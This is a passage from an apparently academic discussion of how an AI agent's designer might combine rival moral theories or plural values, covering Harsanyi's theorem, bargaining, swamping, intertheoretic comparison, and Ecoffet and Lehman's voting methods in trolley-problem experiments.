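Now compare two gambles. One gives an even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0), and the other gives an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). On the wellbeing theory, each gamble is an even chance of 4 or 0, so they are equally good. The same is true on the autonomy theory. By ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall, so

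$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(4, 4) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}U(4, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0, 4),$$

and therefore $U(4, 4) = U(4, 0) + U(0, 4)$.

On the wellbeing theory, (4, 0) is as good as a 40% chance of (10, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise, and on the autonomy theory both are worth 0. Ex-ante Pareto then implies that $U(4, 0) = 0.4\,U(10, 0)$. In the same way, $U(0, 4) = 0.4\,U(0, 10)$. Putting these together gives

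$$U(4, 4) = 0.4\,[\,U(10, 0) + U(0, 10)\,].$$

The coin flip between reporting and keeping silent is worth 0.5 times the sum in brackets, so it beats persuading. Repeating the argument with other scores gives the weighted sum $U(x, y) = ax + by$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants.

Each constant combines the designer's credence in a theory with an exchange rate. Riedener's theorem, which was formulated for rival theories, separates the two by using two unusual kinds of gamble. In the first, the result depends on which theory is true, as if a demon had built a button that makes an animal suffer only if a particular theory is correct. In the second, the theories have stipulated probabilities, as if God had picked the true one with a quantum device. If the designer's rankings of both kinds of gamble satisfy the axioms and fit together as the theorem requires, they determine her credences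 and her exchange rates separately. The theorem also excludes a version of My Favourite Theory that uses the less credible theory only to break ties, because the smallest loss on the favourite theory would then outweigh any gain on the other, which violates continuity.

Some theories may leave certain gambles unranked. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's result to people who each have a set of utility functions instead of one. For every way of picking one function from each person's set, the social ranking must include a weighted sum of the functions picked. Applied to moral theories, the extended result would leave the designer with several weighted sums to consider, but it wouldn't give her a rule such as taking the lower component.

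### Why ex-ante Pareto suits theories better than values

A moral theory is a complete view about what to do, and it can rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. If the designer overrules every theory she finds credible, she must rely on a moral consideration that none of them includes. But if she believes in that consideration, she should have added a theory that includes it.

A value such as autonomy doesn't rank anything. We can calculate how much autonomy to expect from a gamble, but only the pluralist's whole moral view ranks the gamble, and that ranking may depend on how the values combine in each outcome. A pluralist can therefore reject the first step of the proof. If she scores outcomes by their lower component, the gamble between (4, 4) and (0, 0) has an expected score of 2, while the gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 4) has an expected score of 0. Another pluralist might prefer the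 second gamble because it can't leave the patient with nothing. Both could agree that the gambles offer the same expected wellbeing and autonomy.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, ex-ante Pareto connects cases where two benefits arrive together with cases where they arrive separately with equal probability. The difference between these cases can matter to a view that recognises both benefits, but not to a theory that recognises only one.

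On the disagreement reading, the Pareto principle again applies, since the patient and her daughter can each prefer one gamble to another. Harsanyi defended the principle as an expression of individualism, the view that only what is good for particular people matters morally. Some critics accept it for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Peter Diamond rejected another of Harsanyi's premises, independence, in 1967. He argued that if only one of two people can receive a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, whereas independence implies that the toss can't be better than both of its possible results. This objection has force when the components belong to people. Since the robot can't be unfair to a theory, the objection has much less force on the uncertainty reading.

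### Applying the rule before or after taking the average

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the pluralist's disagreement with Harsanyi appears as a choice between two criteria, which differ only if the scalarisation function $u$ is non-linear. A designer who uses the *scalarised expected return* takes the average vector first and then applies $u$:

$$u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big)$$

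To get the *expected scalarised return*, she applies $u$ to the total vector from each run and then takes the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big]$$

If $u$ takes the lower component, the care robot's options compare as follows.

| Option | Expected vector | Scalarised expected return | Expected scalarised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
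| Keep silent | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The robot tosses a coin under the first criterion and persuades the patient under the second. A designer who chose the lower-component rule to protect both values could get a robot that always abandons one of them, because she took the average before applying the rule.

Deschamps and colleagues recommend the scalarised expected return when the average over many runs matters and the expected scalarised return when each run has to go well. They describe an algorithm that picks one of several policies at random before each run and follows it throughout. For the delivery truck with two clients, the algorithm could learn to serve only the first client on some runs and only the second on others. The average is fair, but on every run one client gets nothing and may cancel its contract. They warn that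 random policies can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

Even with the expected scalarised return, the length of a run matters. Suppose each run of the care robot covers two missed doses. Persuading twice gives a total of (8, 8), while reporting once and keeping silent once gives (10, 10). The lower-component rule now favours alternating between the extremes, without any coin toss. A pluralist might accept this because the patient gets some of each value over the two days. Or she might think the robot should respect both values every time, in which case she has to apply the rule to each decision separately.

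A pluralist may also care about both prospects and outcomes. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) discusses one such view, Rowe and Voorhoeve's pluralist egalitarianism, which aims to reduce inequality both in people's prospects and in how well their lives actually go. We could give the care robot a similar rule, with weight $\lambda$ on the scalarised expected return and $1 - \lambda$ on the expected scalarised return. The coin flip would score $5\lambda$ and persuading would score 4, so the robot would toss the coin only if $\lambda$ were above 0.8.

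### Pluralists who use weighted sums

Pluralism does not require a non-linear rule. A pluralist can believe that wellbeing and autonomy both matter in themselves and that a large enough gain in one makes up for the complete loss of the other. She would then accept a weighted sum and reject persuading, as the uncertain designer does.

A pluralist who wants balance can still use the weighted sum if she follows Hedden and Muñoz and makes balance a component of the vector. Suppose reporting and keeping silent each score −3 for balance and persuading scores 0. If wellbeing and autonomy each have weight 0.5 and balance has weight 1, then reporting, keeping silent and the coin flip each total 5 − 3 = 2, while persuading totals 4. The flip also no longer dominates persuading, because its expected vector is (5, 5, −3), which is worse than persuading on balance.

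On the uncertainty reading, a third column would need a third theory. Hardly anyone believes that only balance matters, but the designer could add a pluralist theory that values both wellbeing and autonomy and scores each outcome by the lower of the two. If all three theories share a scale, persuading is worth 4 on each of them, so its expected choice-worthiness is 4 whatever her credences are. Suppose she gives the pluralist theory a credence of 0.3 and the other two 0.35 each. Reporting, keeping silent and the flip then each have an expected choice-worthiness of 3.5, so the robot should persuade the patient. Persuading is still best at any credence above 0.2 in the pluralist theory, provided she splits the rest evenly between the other two.

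Harsanyi's argument therefore restricts how the designer combines complete theories, but not the formula inside each theory. In the two-level model from the previous section, the credence-weighted sum at the upper level is linear, while each lower-level function $U_k$ can have any shape.

### Theories with their own attitudes to risk

The theories so far have been neutral about risk. But a theory on which only wellbeing matters might imply that being sure of modest care is better than gambling on excellent care. We can represent this, for example, by giving a score of $x$ a utility of $\sqrt{x}$. Persuading then has a utility of 2 on each theory, while the coin flip has an expected utility of $0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$. Both theories now rank persuading above the flip, so ex-ante Pareto does too.

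With even weights, persuading also beats reporting and keeping silent, which get 1.58 each. There is a simple test for when this is possible. Let $q_1$ be the probability of a 10 (with a 0 otherwise) that would be exactly as good as persuading on the wellbeing theory, and let $q_2$ be the corresponding probability on the autonomy theory. Some weighted sum makes persuading better than both extremes if and only if

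$$q_1 + q_2 > 1.$$

If the theories are neutral about risk, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 0.4 each and sum to 0.8. With square roots, they are about 0.63 each and sum to 1.26. So the earlier claim that no weighted sum selects persuading depends on what the 4s in the table mean. If they are only points on scales of health and independence, a rule that looks non-linear in the scores may be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities.

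Allowing theories to differ about risk creates a further problem. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that these rules fail because they rest on the false assumption that value can be meaningfully compared between moral theories.

Differences about risk make such comparisons doubtful. Suppose a designer is sure that only wellbeing matters but is evenly divided between a risk-neutral theory and a risk-averse one that takes the square root of the wellbeing score. The robot can secure a score of 4 for certain or take an even chance of 10 or 0. Each outcome contains the same amount of wellbeing on both theories, but the result still depends on where we match their scales.

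| Score that has a utility of 1 on both theories | Certain 4: neutral, averse, average | Even chance of 10 or 0: neutral, averse, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40, 0.63, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.25, 0.79, 1.02 |

If a score of 10 has the same utility on both theories, the robot should take the certain 4. If instead a score of 4 has the same utility on both, it should gamble. Neither theory implies that either way of matching utilities is correct. A theory's treatment of risk may also violate independence, in which case neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Riedener's applies to it.

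### A designer who wants to avoid moral risk

The designer might be cautious even if neither of her theories is. Suppose she finds them equally likely and wants to avoid doing something that is worth nothing on the true theory. She could take the square root of the choice-worthiness of the action the robot ends up taking, then average over both the coin and the theories. Reporting gets $0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, and so does the coin flip, which also has an even chance of being worth 10 or 0. Persuading gets 2, so the robot should persuade the patient. A pluralist who thinks that each extra point of wellbeing or autonomy matters less than the last could use the same formula.

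But this choice conflicts with ex-ante Pareto, because both theories still imply that the flip is better than persuading. To satisfy ex-ante Pareto, the designer could first calculate each option's expected choice-worthiness on each theory, then take square roots and average over the theories. The flip now gets $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, because its expected choice-worthiness is 5 on both theories. Persuading still gets 2 and reporting 1.58, so the robot should toss the coin to hedge between the theories. The designer's ranking now violates independence, since the gamble is better than both of its possible results.

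A designer who is cautious in either of these ways must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Caution about moral risk is not obviously irrational, but the robot's behaviour depends on which premise she gives up. I think she has better reason to keep ex-ante Pareto, because it is hard to justify overruling all the theories she takes seriously when they agree.

### Splitting by credence

Some philosophers reject the idea that a morally uncertain person should look for the best bet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and finds two moral theories credible. Under one, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and under the other, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences, and they report that philanthropists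 already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

Maximising expected choice-worthiness rarely has this result. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in the second, on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives $d$ per cent of her money to deworming, its expected choice-worthiness is

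$$0.6\,(100 + 4d) + 0.4\,(500 - 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.$$

Expected choice-worthiness is highest when $d = 100$, so soup kitchens should get nothing. The rule would recommend a proportional split only if the benefits of extra money diminished at exactly the right rate. For instance, if each theory measured success by the logarithm of what its own charity received, on a common scale, the expected choice-worthiness would be $0.6 \ln d + 0.4 \ln(100 - d)$, which is highest when $d = 60$.

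Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer looking for a good compromise between moral theories to looking for an optimal gamble. They imagine a market in which a representative of each theory owns a share of Jane's money equal to Jane's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals that benefit both sides. Where several deals are possible, the model uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains relative to no deal. In Jane's case, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the money stays split 60 to 40.

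Bargaining matters more when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. Suppose one theory favours funding fertility treatment and another, equally credible, favours funding contraception. If each got half the money, the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets are somewhat worthwhile under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

When a choice can't be divided, it is instead settled by a theory picked by lottery, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's credence in it. In one case, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone can block either shaft to save the animals inside, or block neither, in which case 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She gives equal credence to a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

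| Option | Animals count equally | A canary counts 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Lottery between the theories' favourites | 15 | 7.5 |

On both views, blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery, so the representatives agree to it. The expected-value rule would also recommend it on the scale in this table, since its expected choice-worthiness is 13.5, compared with 12.5 for saving the canaries.

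With the care robot's figures and even credences, however, each representative expects 5 from the lottery and 4 from persuading the patient, so neither will agree to persuade. Changing the credences doesn't help, because at least one representative always expects 5 or more from the lottery. The method is designed to find compromises, but here it selects the coin toss over the compromise of persuading the patient.

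The paper's three authors disagree about whether an agent should leave such decisions to chance. In their version of the trolley problem, pushing a man named George in front of a trolley would save two strangers. If we give a credence of 0.1 to a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 to one that forbids it, the lottery creates a 10% chance that we kill him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore also offer a version without real lotteries, in which the agent does whatever the lottery would most probably select. Under this version, we should leave George alone, and a care robot with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 should report the patient.

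Bargaining also depends on how we group decisions. In an example from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between two charities. The choice of charity matters much more under one theory, and the choice about killing matters much more under the other. If Jenny considers both choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under it, but if she considers them separately, the bargaining model randomises each time. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the options should be whatever plans the agent can decide on at the time. People can't settle a plan for the rest of their lives, so this limits the size of the bargain. But a learning agent's policy already covers every situation in its model, so their answer seems to imply one very large bargain over the whole policy.

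Splitting is easier to defend on the pluralist reading. A donor who thinks both causes matter, and that each matters less as it receives more, has an ordinary reason to fund both. Jane, however, thinks one of her two theories is mistaken. To justify splitting her money, we have to treat theories as if they were people with a right to a fair share of it, and it isn't clear what would give them that right.

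### Overruling every theory without any gamble

Szabo and Modgil describe a conflict with the weak Pareto principle that involves no coin or lottery. The principle requires that an option strictly better than another on every theory also rank higher overall. Their method can violate it because it adjusts credences separately for each action.

In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The room on the left contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics, and the room on the right has an unconscious patient in it. The robot can deal with only one fire. It has a credence of 0.6 in act-utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't.

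The robot has little computing power, so its predictions are unreliable. It therefore multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever the theory's score depends on predicting consequences. The two-level theory's score of 3 for the room on the right is the only one that avoids this penalty, because it comes from a rule about saving lives. The robot then rescales the credences to sum to 1 for each room, which gives the following figures.

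| Theory | Credence for the left room | Score for the left room | Credence for the right room | Score for the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The left room is better on both theories, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a wide class of methods, including expected choice-worthiness with either of their ways of adjusting credences. It requires only that one theory's score for the worse option exceed another theory's score for the better option, as 3 exceeds 1 here. A context can then reverse the ranking by shifting nearly all the credence to the first theory for the worse option and to the second theory for the better option.

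They argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of male applicants than female ones, although women did as well as men or better in many departments. The overall figures favoured men because a larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The robot's credences are distributed differently for the two rooms, just as men and women were distributed differently across departments.

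The analogy explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the weights. Men and women applied to different departments, but the probability that a moral theory is true can't depend on which room the robot is considering. The robot doubts its prediction that the blockade will last, and it could correct the scores directly. If it lowered both theories' scores for the left room by 2, the right room would be better on both, and the robot could go there without overruling either theory.

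Szabo and Modgil mainly use credences to represent how many people endorse a theory, which makes the adjustment easier to understand. People who endorse utilitarianism may not want a slow robot to apply it to a question that it can't work out. But the method has another problem on either reading, because the robot's decision to save the patient or the insulin depends on where the designer put act-utilitarianism's zero. Adding 3 to both of the theory's scores doesn't change which room it favors or by how much, and with fixed credences the overall ranking wouldn't change either. With credences that differ between rooms, the left room now gets $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 4 = 4$ and the right room gets $0.13 \times 3 + 0.87 \times 3 = 3$, so the robot goes left.

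## Putting the components on one scale

The firefighting robot's choice depended on where its designer set the zero point on one theory's scale. Fixed credences remove that dependence, but the choice still depends on the size of each theory's unit.

### Theories without a common unit

A utilitarian can score an action by counting the people it harms. A deontologist who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it can also score actions, but those scores measure something other than the number of people harmed. In trolley experiments from 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman scored diverting a trolley onto a bystander as −1 under deontology and doing nothing as 0. They then tried a "boosted" version with scores of −10 and 0, which represents the same theory in a different unit.

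The choice of version still affects the agent. Suppose the trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it, so utilitarianism scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −5. If the designer's credence in utilitarianism is $C$ and deontology's penalty for diverting is $k$, diverting has the higher expected choice-worthiness when

$$4C > k(1 - C).$$

With a penalty of 1, the agent diverts the trolley at any credence in utilitarianism above 0.2. Raising the penalty to 10 raises that threshold to about 0.71, even though the designer's moral beliefs stay the same.

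Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two obstacles to finding a common unit. The Reference Problem arises when theories differ on what choice-worthiness is and no further theory can convert one conception into the other. The Scale Problem can arise even between similar theories. For example, someone may be certain that healthcare should give priority to patients who are worse off, but unsure how much. The possible versions of this view share an account of what makes a treatment choice-worthy, but nothing in them determines how their scales line up. Other moral views have no scale at all. The Ten Commandments forbid coveting and require keeping the Sabbath, but they don't rank the two or give either a number.

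### How an improbable theory can take over

A common unit creates a different problem. Suppose the care robot's designer has a credence of 0.999 in a theory on which reporting the patient is better by 1 unit, and 0.001 in a theory on which keeping silent is better by 10,000. The first theory contributes 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 in favour of reporting, and the second contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 in favour of silence. The robot should therefore keep silent, although its designer is almost certain that the theory favouring silence is false.

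Philosophers call this swamping. It can happen with large finite numbers, and the credence doesn't have to be tiny. Makins describes a lottery winner with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that gives family special importance and 0.4 in an impartial one. The family theory scores giving the money to relatives at 60 and giving it to a malaria charity at 40. The impartial theory scores them at 10 and 1,000. The expected choice-worthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the charity ranks higher even though the winner finds the family theory more credible.

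Preventing swamping without losing something useful is hard. We wear seatbelts because a crash would be terrible, even though one is unlikely on any given trip, and a method that ignored improbable moral disasters would seem reckless. Makins keeps the formula but replaces the value a theory gives to an option with how much the person choosing would want the option if she supposed that the theory was true. All the numbers then measure the strength of one person's desires, so he argues that neither the Reference Problem nor the Scale Problem arises. She can also form a desire on the supposition that a commandment is true, even if the commandment provides no number. Swamping becomes less common because her desires may be less extreme than the values in a theory.

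This proposal fits a person spending her own winnings better than a designer programming a care robot. Makins defends it as an account of how people can best pursue what they want, and he accepts that those desires may still deserve moral criticism. A patient whose wishes the robot overrides could reasonably object that the designer's lack of enthusiasm for the autonomy theory is no reason to discount it. If the designer wants only to do what is right, her desires may match the theories' scores exactly, and the swamping problem returns. Makins replies that a person with such extreme desires may have no grounds for complaint when those desires determine her choice. Even if so, she would still be acting on a theory she gives one chance in a thousand.

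A pluralist's weighted sum can also let one component decide the result. If she gives autonomy a weight of 0.001 and 10,000 units of it are at stake, autonomy may do so. But she believes that all 10,000 units are real, and her weight already expresses how much each one matters. If the result seems wrong to her, she has a reason to change the weight or the formula. The uncertain designer may be confident in all her inputs and still object to the result.

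### Comparing theories that share a value

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, argues that we can sometimes compare theories by looking at what they have in common. In his main example, Clara is sure that pleasure matters morally but unsure whether beauty does too. She has a credence of $p$ in a theory on which only pleasure matters and $1 - p$ in one on which both do. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and he defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. If both theories value pleasure equally, Clara can calculate the expected value of an option $O$ as

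$$EV(O) = \text{hedons}(O) + (1 - p) \times \text{aesthetons}(O).$$

Suppose one option provides 5 hedons and no beauty, and another provides 3 hedons and 4 aesthetons. With $p = 0.6$, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, so Clara should choose the first.

The care robot's two theories are harder to compare because they have no value in common. The philosopher James Hudson argued in 1989 that this difficulty can't be overcome. If a person is undecided between a theory on which only pleasure has value and one on which only self-realisation does, she is certain that one of the two is worthless, so she can't believe that any exchange rate between them is correct. Tarsney answers that a third theory can supply the rate. Suppose the designer also has some credence in a pluralist theory on which a unit of autonomy is worth two units of wellbeing. If autonomy is worth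 as much on this theory as on the autonomy theory, and wellbeing as much as on the wellbeing theory, then a unit on the autonomy theory is worth two on the wellbeing theory.

With credences of 0.5 in the wellbeing theory, 0.4 in the autonomy theory and 0.1 in the pluralist one, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Wellbeing theory (0.5) | Autonomy theory (0.4) | Pluralist theory (0.1) | Expected choice-worthiness |
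|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Keep silent | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Persuade | 4 | 8 | 12 | 6.4 |

The robot should keep silent. The designer thinks the pluralist theory is probably false, and the theory has little direct effect on these totals, but it sets the exchange rate for the whole table.

The method works only if the shared value is worth the same on each theory. Tarsney gives a case in which it might not be. Clara might believe that if only pleasure matters, its value is an objective fact, and that if other things matter too, morality is just the pursuit of what people happen to value. Pleasure would then have value on both theories, but perhaps not the same amount. The exchange rate between values must also be the same on each pluralist theory. If autonomy is worth a quarter of a unit of wellbeing on one and four units on another, the two-envelopes problem returns.

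Sometimes only a rough comparison is possible. In another of Tarsney's examples, Simone is undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice as much weight as people above it. The second theory might give the worse off more weight than utilitarianism does, or the better off less. If the theory's explanation of the priority doesn't settle which, Simone can still assume that it gives the worse off between one and two times as much weight as utilitarianism does. One option may then have the higher expected value throughout this range.

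Tarsney also shows that theories can share a rule for dealing with risk instead of a value. Suppose David believes in absolute prohibitions and thinks that one applies whenever he is more than 50% sure that its conditions hold. He could save ten people by killing Thomas, who may be an innocent threat or a deliberate attacker. David is also unsure whether killing innocent threats is forbidden. If he is 70% sure that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% sure that the prohibition exists, the probability that killing Thomas would violate a real prohibition is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so David may kill him. He can decide this without comparing how wrong the killing would be on different theories.

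Tarsney concedes that groups of theories that permit such comparisons may be "few, small, and far between". He suggests that if groups can't be compared with each other, an agent could weigh the theories within each group and then make a best guess about which group is right. This would reduce My Favourite Theory's problem with splitting, because groups are broader than individual theories. But a designer undecided between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition would still have to guess.

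### Giving theories an equal say

Another approach gives theories equal influence without trying to find what their units are really worth. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that theories be scaled in every choice so that their best options all get the same score, and their worst options all get the same lower score. As Tarsney explains, the exchange rate between two theories then varies from one choice to the next, and following the rule can leave a person with a plan that is worse than an alternative on every theory she finds credible.

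Ecoffet and Lehman start from a principle they call Proportional Say, which is that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They recommend first merging comparable theories by taking their expected choice-worthiness. They then combine the remaining theories by voting, and offer two systems for this.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. All the programs start a run with the same budget, and at every step each casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The agent multiplies each vote by the credence in that program's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts an amount for the votes from each program's budget. In the main experiments, this amount is the total absolute size of the program's votes, so a vote of −3 uses as much of the budget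 as a vote of 3. If a program's votes would exceed its remaining budget, the agent shrinks them to fit, and the program can't vote again until the next run. Each program learns by trial and error to maximize choice-worthiness according to its own theory. Ideally, the programs reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own votes.

This system rewards tactical voting. A program whose theory barely prefers one action may spend its whole budget on it, so its votes can exaggerate how much the theory has at stake. Variance voting removes the opportunity by calculating each theory's votes from its preferences. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the total choice-worthiness that theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. If there are $k$ actions and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of their $Q_i$ values, the typical spread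 of the theory's scores is the square root of

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s, a) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the expectation covers the states that the agent encounters. Theory $i$'s vote for each action is then

$$\text{vote}_i(s, a) = \big(Q_i(s, a) - \mu_i(s)\big) \Big/ \sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. As in Nash voting, the agent multiplies the votes by the credences $C_i$, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Subtracting the average removes the effect of each theory's zero, and dividing by the spread removes the effect of its unit.

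Ecoffet and Lehman show how variance voting is related to Nash voting. Suppose the programs in Nash voting must vote in line with their theories' real preferences and can choose only the zero and the unit of their scales. If each vote uses up budget equal to its square and the votes don't affect the sequence of states, a program gets the most influence from its budget by subtracting $\mu_i(s)$ and dividing by $\sigma_i$. Variance voting is therefore Nash voting in which programs have to vote honestly, at least under these conditions.

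The agent also needs to learn the $Q_i$ values correctly. In one environment, it can save people by pushing a large man in front of the trolley, but first it has to lie to a guard. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, assumes for each theory that the next action will be the one that theory rates highest. The utilitarian part of the agent therefore votes strongly for the lie, because its estimate assumes that a push will follow, but the deontological part then outvotes the push. The useless lie is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by updating each theory's estimate with the action that the combined policy takes next. The useless lie then occurs only in rare cases, which they attribute to unstable training.

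### What happened in the trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested these systems on small grids in which a trolley moves right at every step towards $X$ people. They varied $X$ from 1 to 10 and trained each agent under many credences, so that they could see how its decisions would change if the designer's credences changed.

In the classic problem, the agent can save the $X$ people by diverting the trolley towards one bystander. Under Nash voting, the agent followed the theory with the higher credence whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. With only one decision to make, neither program could gain by saving any of its budget. When each run contained two trolley problems and the number of people threatened in the second wasn't revealed in advance, the programs saved some of their budgets in low-stakes cases, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to $X$.

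Variance voting was sensitive to $X$ even with one problem per run. A simplified calculation shows why. Treat the problem as a single choice between two options, with all values of $X$ from 1 to 10 equally likely. The spread is then about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so the agent diverts the trolley when

$$C\,\frac{X - 1}{2.6} > (1 - C)\,\frac{1}{0.5}.$$

With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if $X$ is above about 6.2. If deontology's penalty were 10 instead of 1, its spread would be 5 instead of 0.5, and the result would be the same. But the agent's sensitivity to stakes depends on averaging over different values of $X$. If every run had the same $X$, utilitarianism's spread would be $(X - 1)/2$, and the theory with the higher credence would win regardless of the stakes, as in Nash voting.

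The second environment offers a compromise. The agent can push the large man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Deontology gives pushing the lowest score. The last column below applies the same simplified calculation to variance voting, with five people on the track and equal credences. It leaves out the averages $\mu_i$ because they don't affect the ranking.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Variance-voting total when $X = 5$ |
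|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −1.40 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Do nothing | −$X$ | 0 | −1.09 |

Ecoffet and Lehman's variance-voting agent chose the compromise of diverting the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as $X$ rose. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting chose only between pushing and doing nothing, because the theory with even slightly more credence could impose its favourite option. Nash voting occasionally produced the compromise when the programs trained without knowing which theory they were facing, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

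Variance voting had a different fault, which appeared in a third environment where the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. No version of the agent chose doomsday, since it ranks last on both theories, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than that of deontology's, so the difference between utilitarianism's scores for the other options counts for less. In the simplified calculation with five people on the track, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.89 to divert the trolley, up from about 0.57 without doomsday.

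Removing options that every theory ranks below some alternative before calculating the spread would not always solve the problem. As Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a third theory with a tiny credence might favour doomsday, and the option would then have to go back in. They connect the problem to Arrow's theorem, which says that a fixed voting rule without randomness can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives unless one voter always gets its way. Variance voting respects unanimity but is affected by irrelevant alternatives. Nash voting was immune to the doomsday option, and they speculate, without proof, that it ignores irrelevant alternatives but can violate unanimity.

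These experiments illustrate how the systems work but don't establish how reliably agents learn them. Ecoffet and Lehman chose every theory's scores by hand and trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. When the decisions kept changing during training, they presented the snapshot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Nash voting was often unstable, and it may have had no stable equilibrium when each run contained two of the three-option problems.

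### Why equal influence is wrong for plural values

Suppose the components are avoiding harm and keeping promises, and the agent has two options. Option X scores −100 for avoiding harm and 1 for keeping a promise, and option Y scores 0 for both. If this is the agent's only choice, the spread is 50 for avoiding harm and 0.5 for keeping promises. Variance voting therefore turns X's scores into −1 and 1, and Y's into 1 and −1. With credences of 0.49 for the harm theory and 0.51 for the promise theory, the totals are

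$$X: \; 0.49 \times (-1) + 0.51 \times 1 = 0.02, \qquad Y: \; 0.49 \times 1 + 0.51 \times (-1) = -0.02.$$

The agent picks X, but a pluralist who thinks a unit of harm matters as much as a unit of promise-keeping gives X a total of −99 and Y a total of 0, so she picks Y.

The uncertain designer can defend X if the two theories have no common unit, because then the 100 and the 1 don't show that more is at stake on the harm theory. She could equally have written 1 and 1, or 1 and 100. She knows only that the theories disagree and that the promise theory is slightly more likely to be true. But the pluralist's moral view already includes a comparison between the units, and variance voting discards it. Replacing the credences with the pluralist's trade-off weights wouldn't help, because the algorithm would divide those weights by the spreads too.

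More experience can correct the choice between X and Y but distort the agent's other choices. Suppose the choice between X and Y makes up 1% of the agent's choices, and the other 99% each set one unit of harm against one unit of promise-keeping. The spread for harm falls from 50 to about 5, and the agent now picks Y. But in its ordinary choices it keeps the promise, and would do so even if that caused up to about ten units of harm, because the rare disaster has made harm count for less. The pluralist would reject this too, since the possibility of a disaster elsewhere doesn't make ordinary injuries less important.

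Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers might use their methods outside moral uncertainty, because balancing the influence of rewards that interact in complicated ways can be easier than choosing weights for them. That may be reasonable when the designer has no firm view about how the rewards compare. But on the pluralist reading, a moral view includes a view about how the values compare, unless some of them are incomparable.

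### Splitting a theory and listing a duty twice

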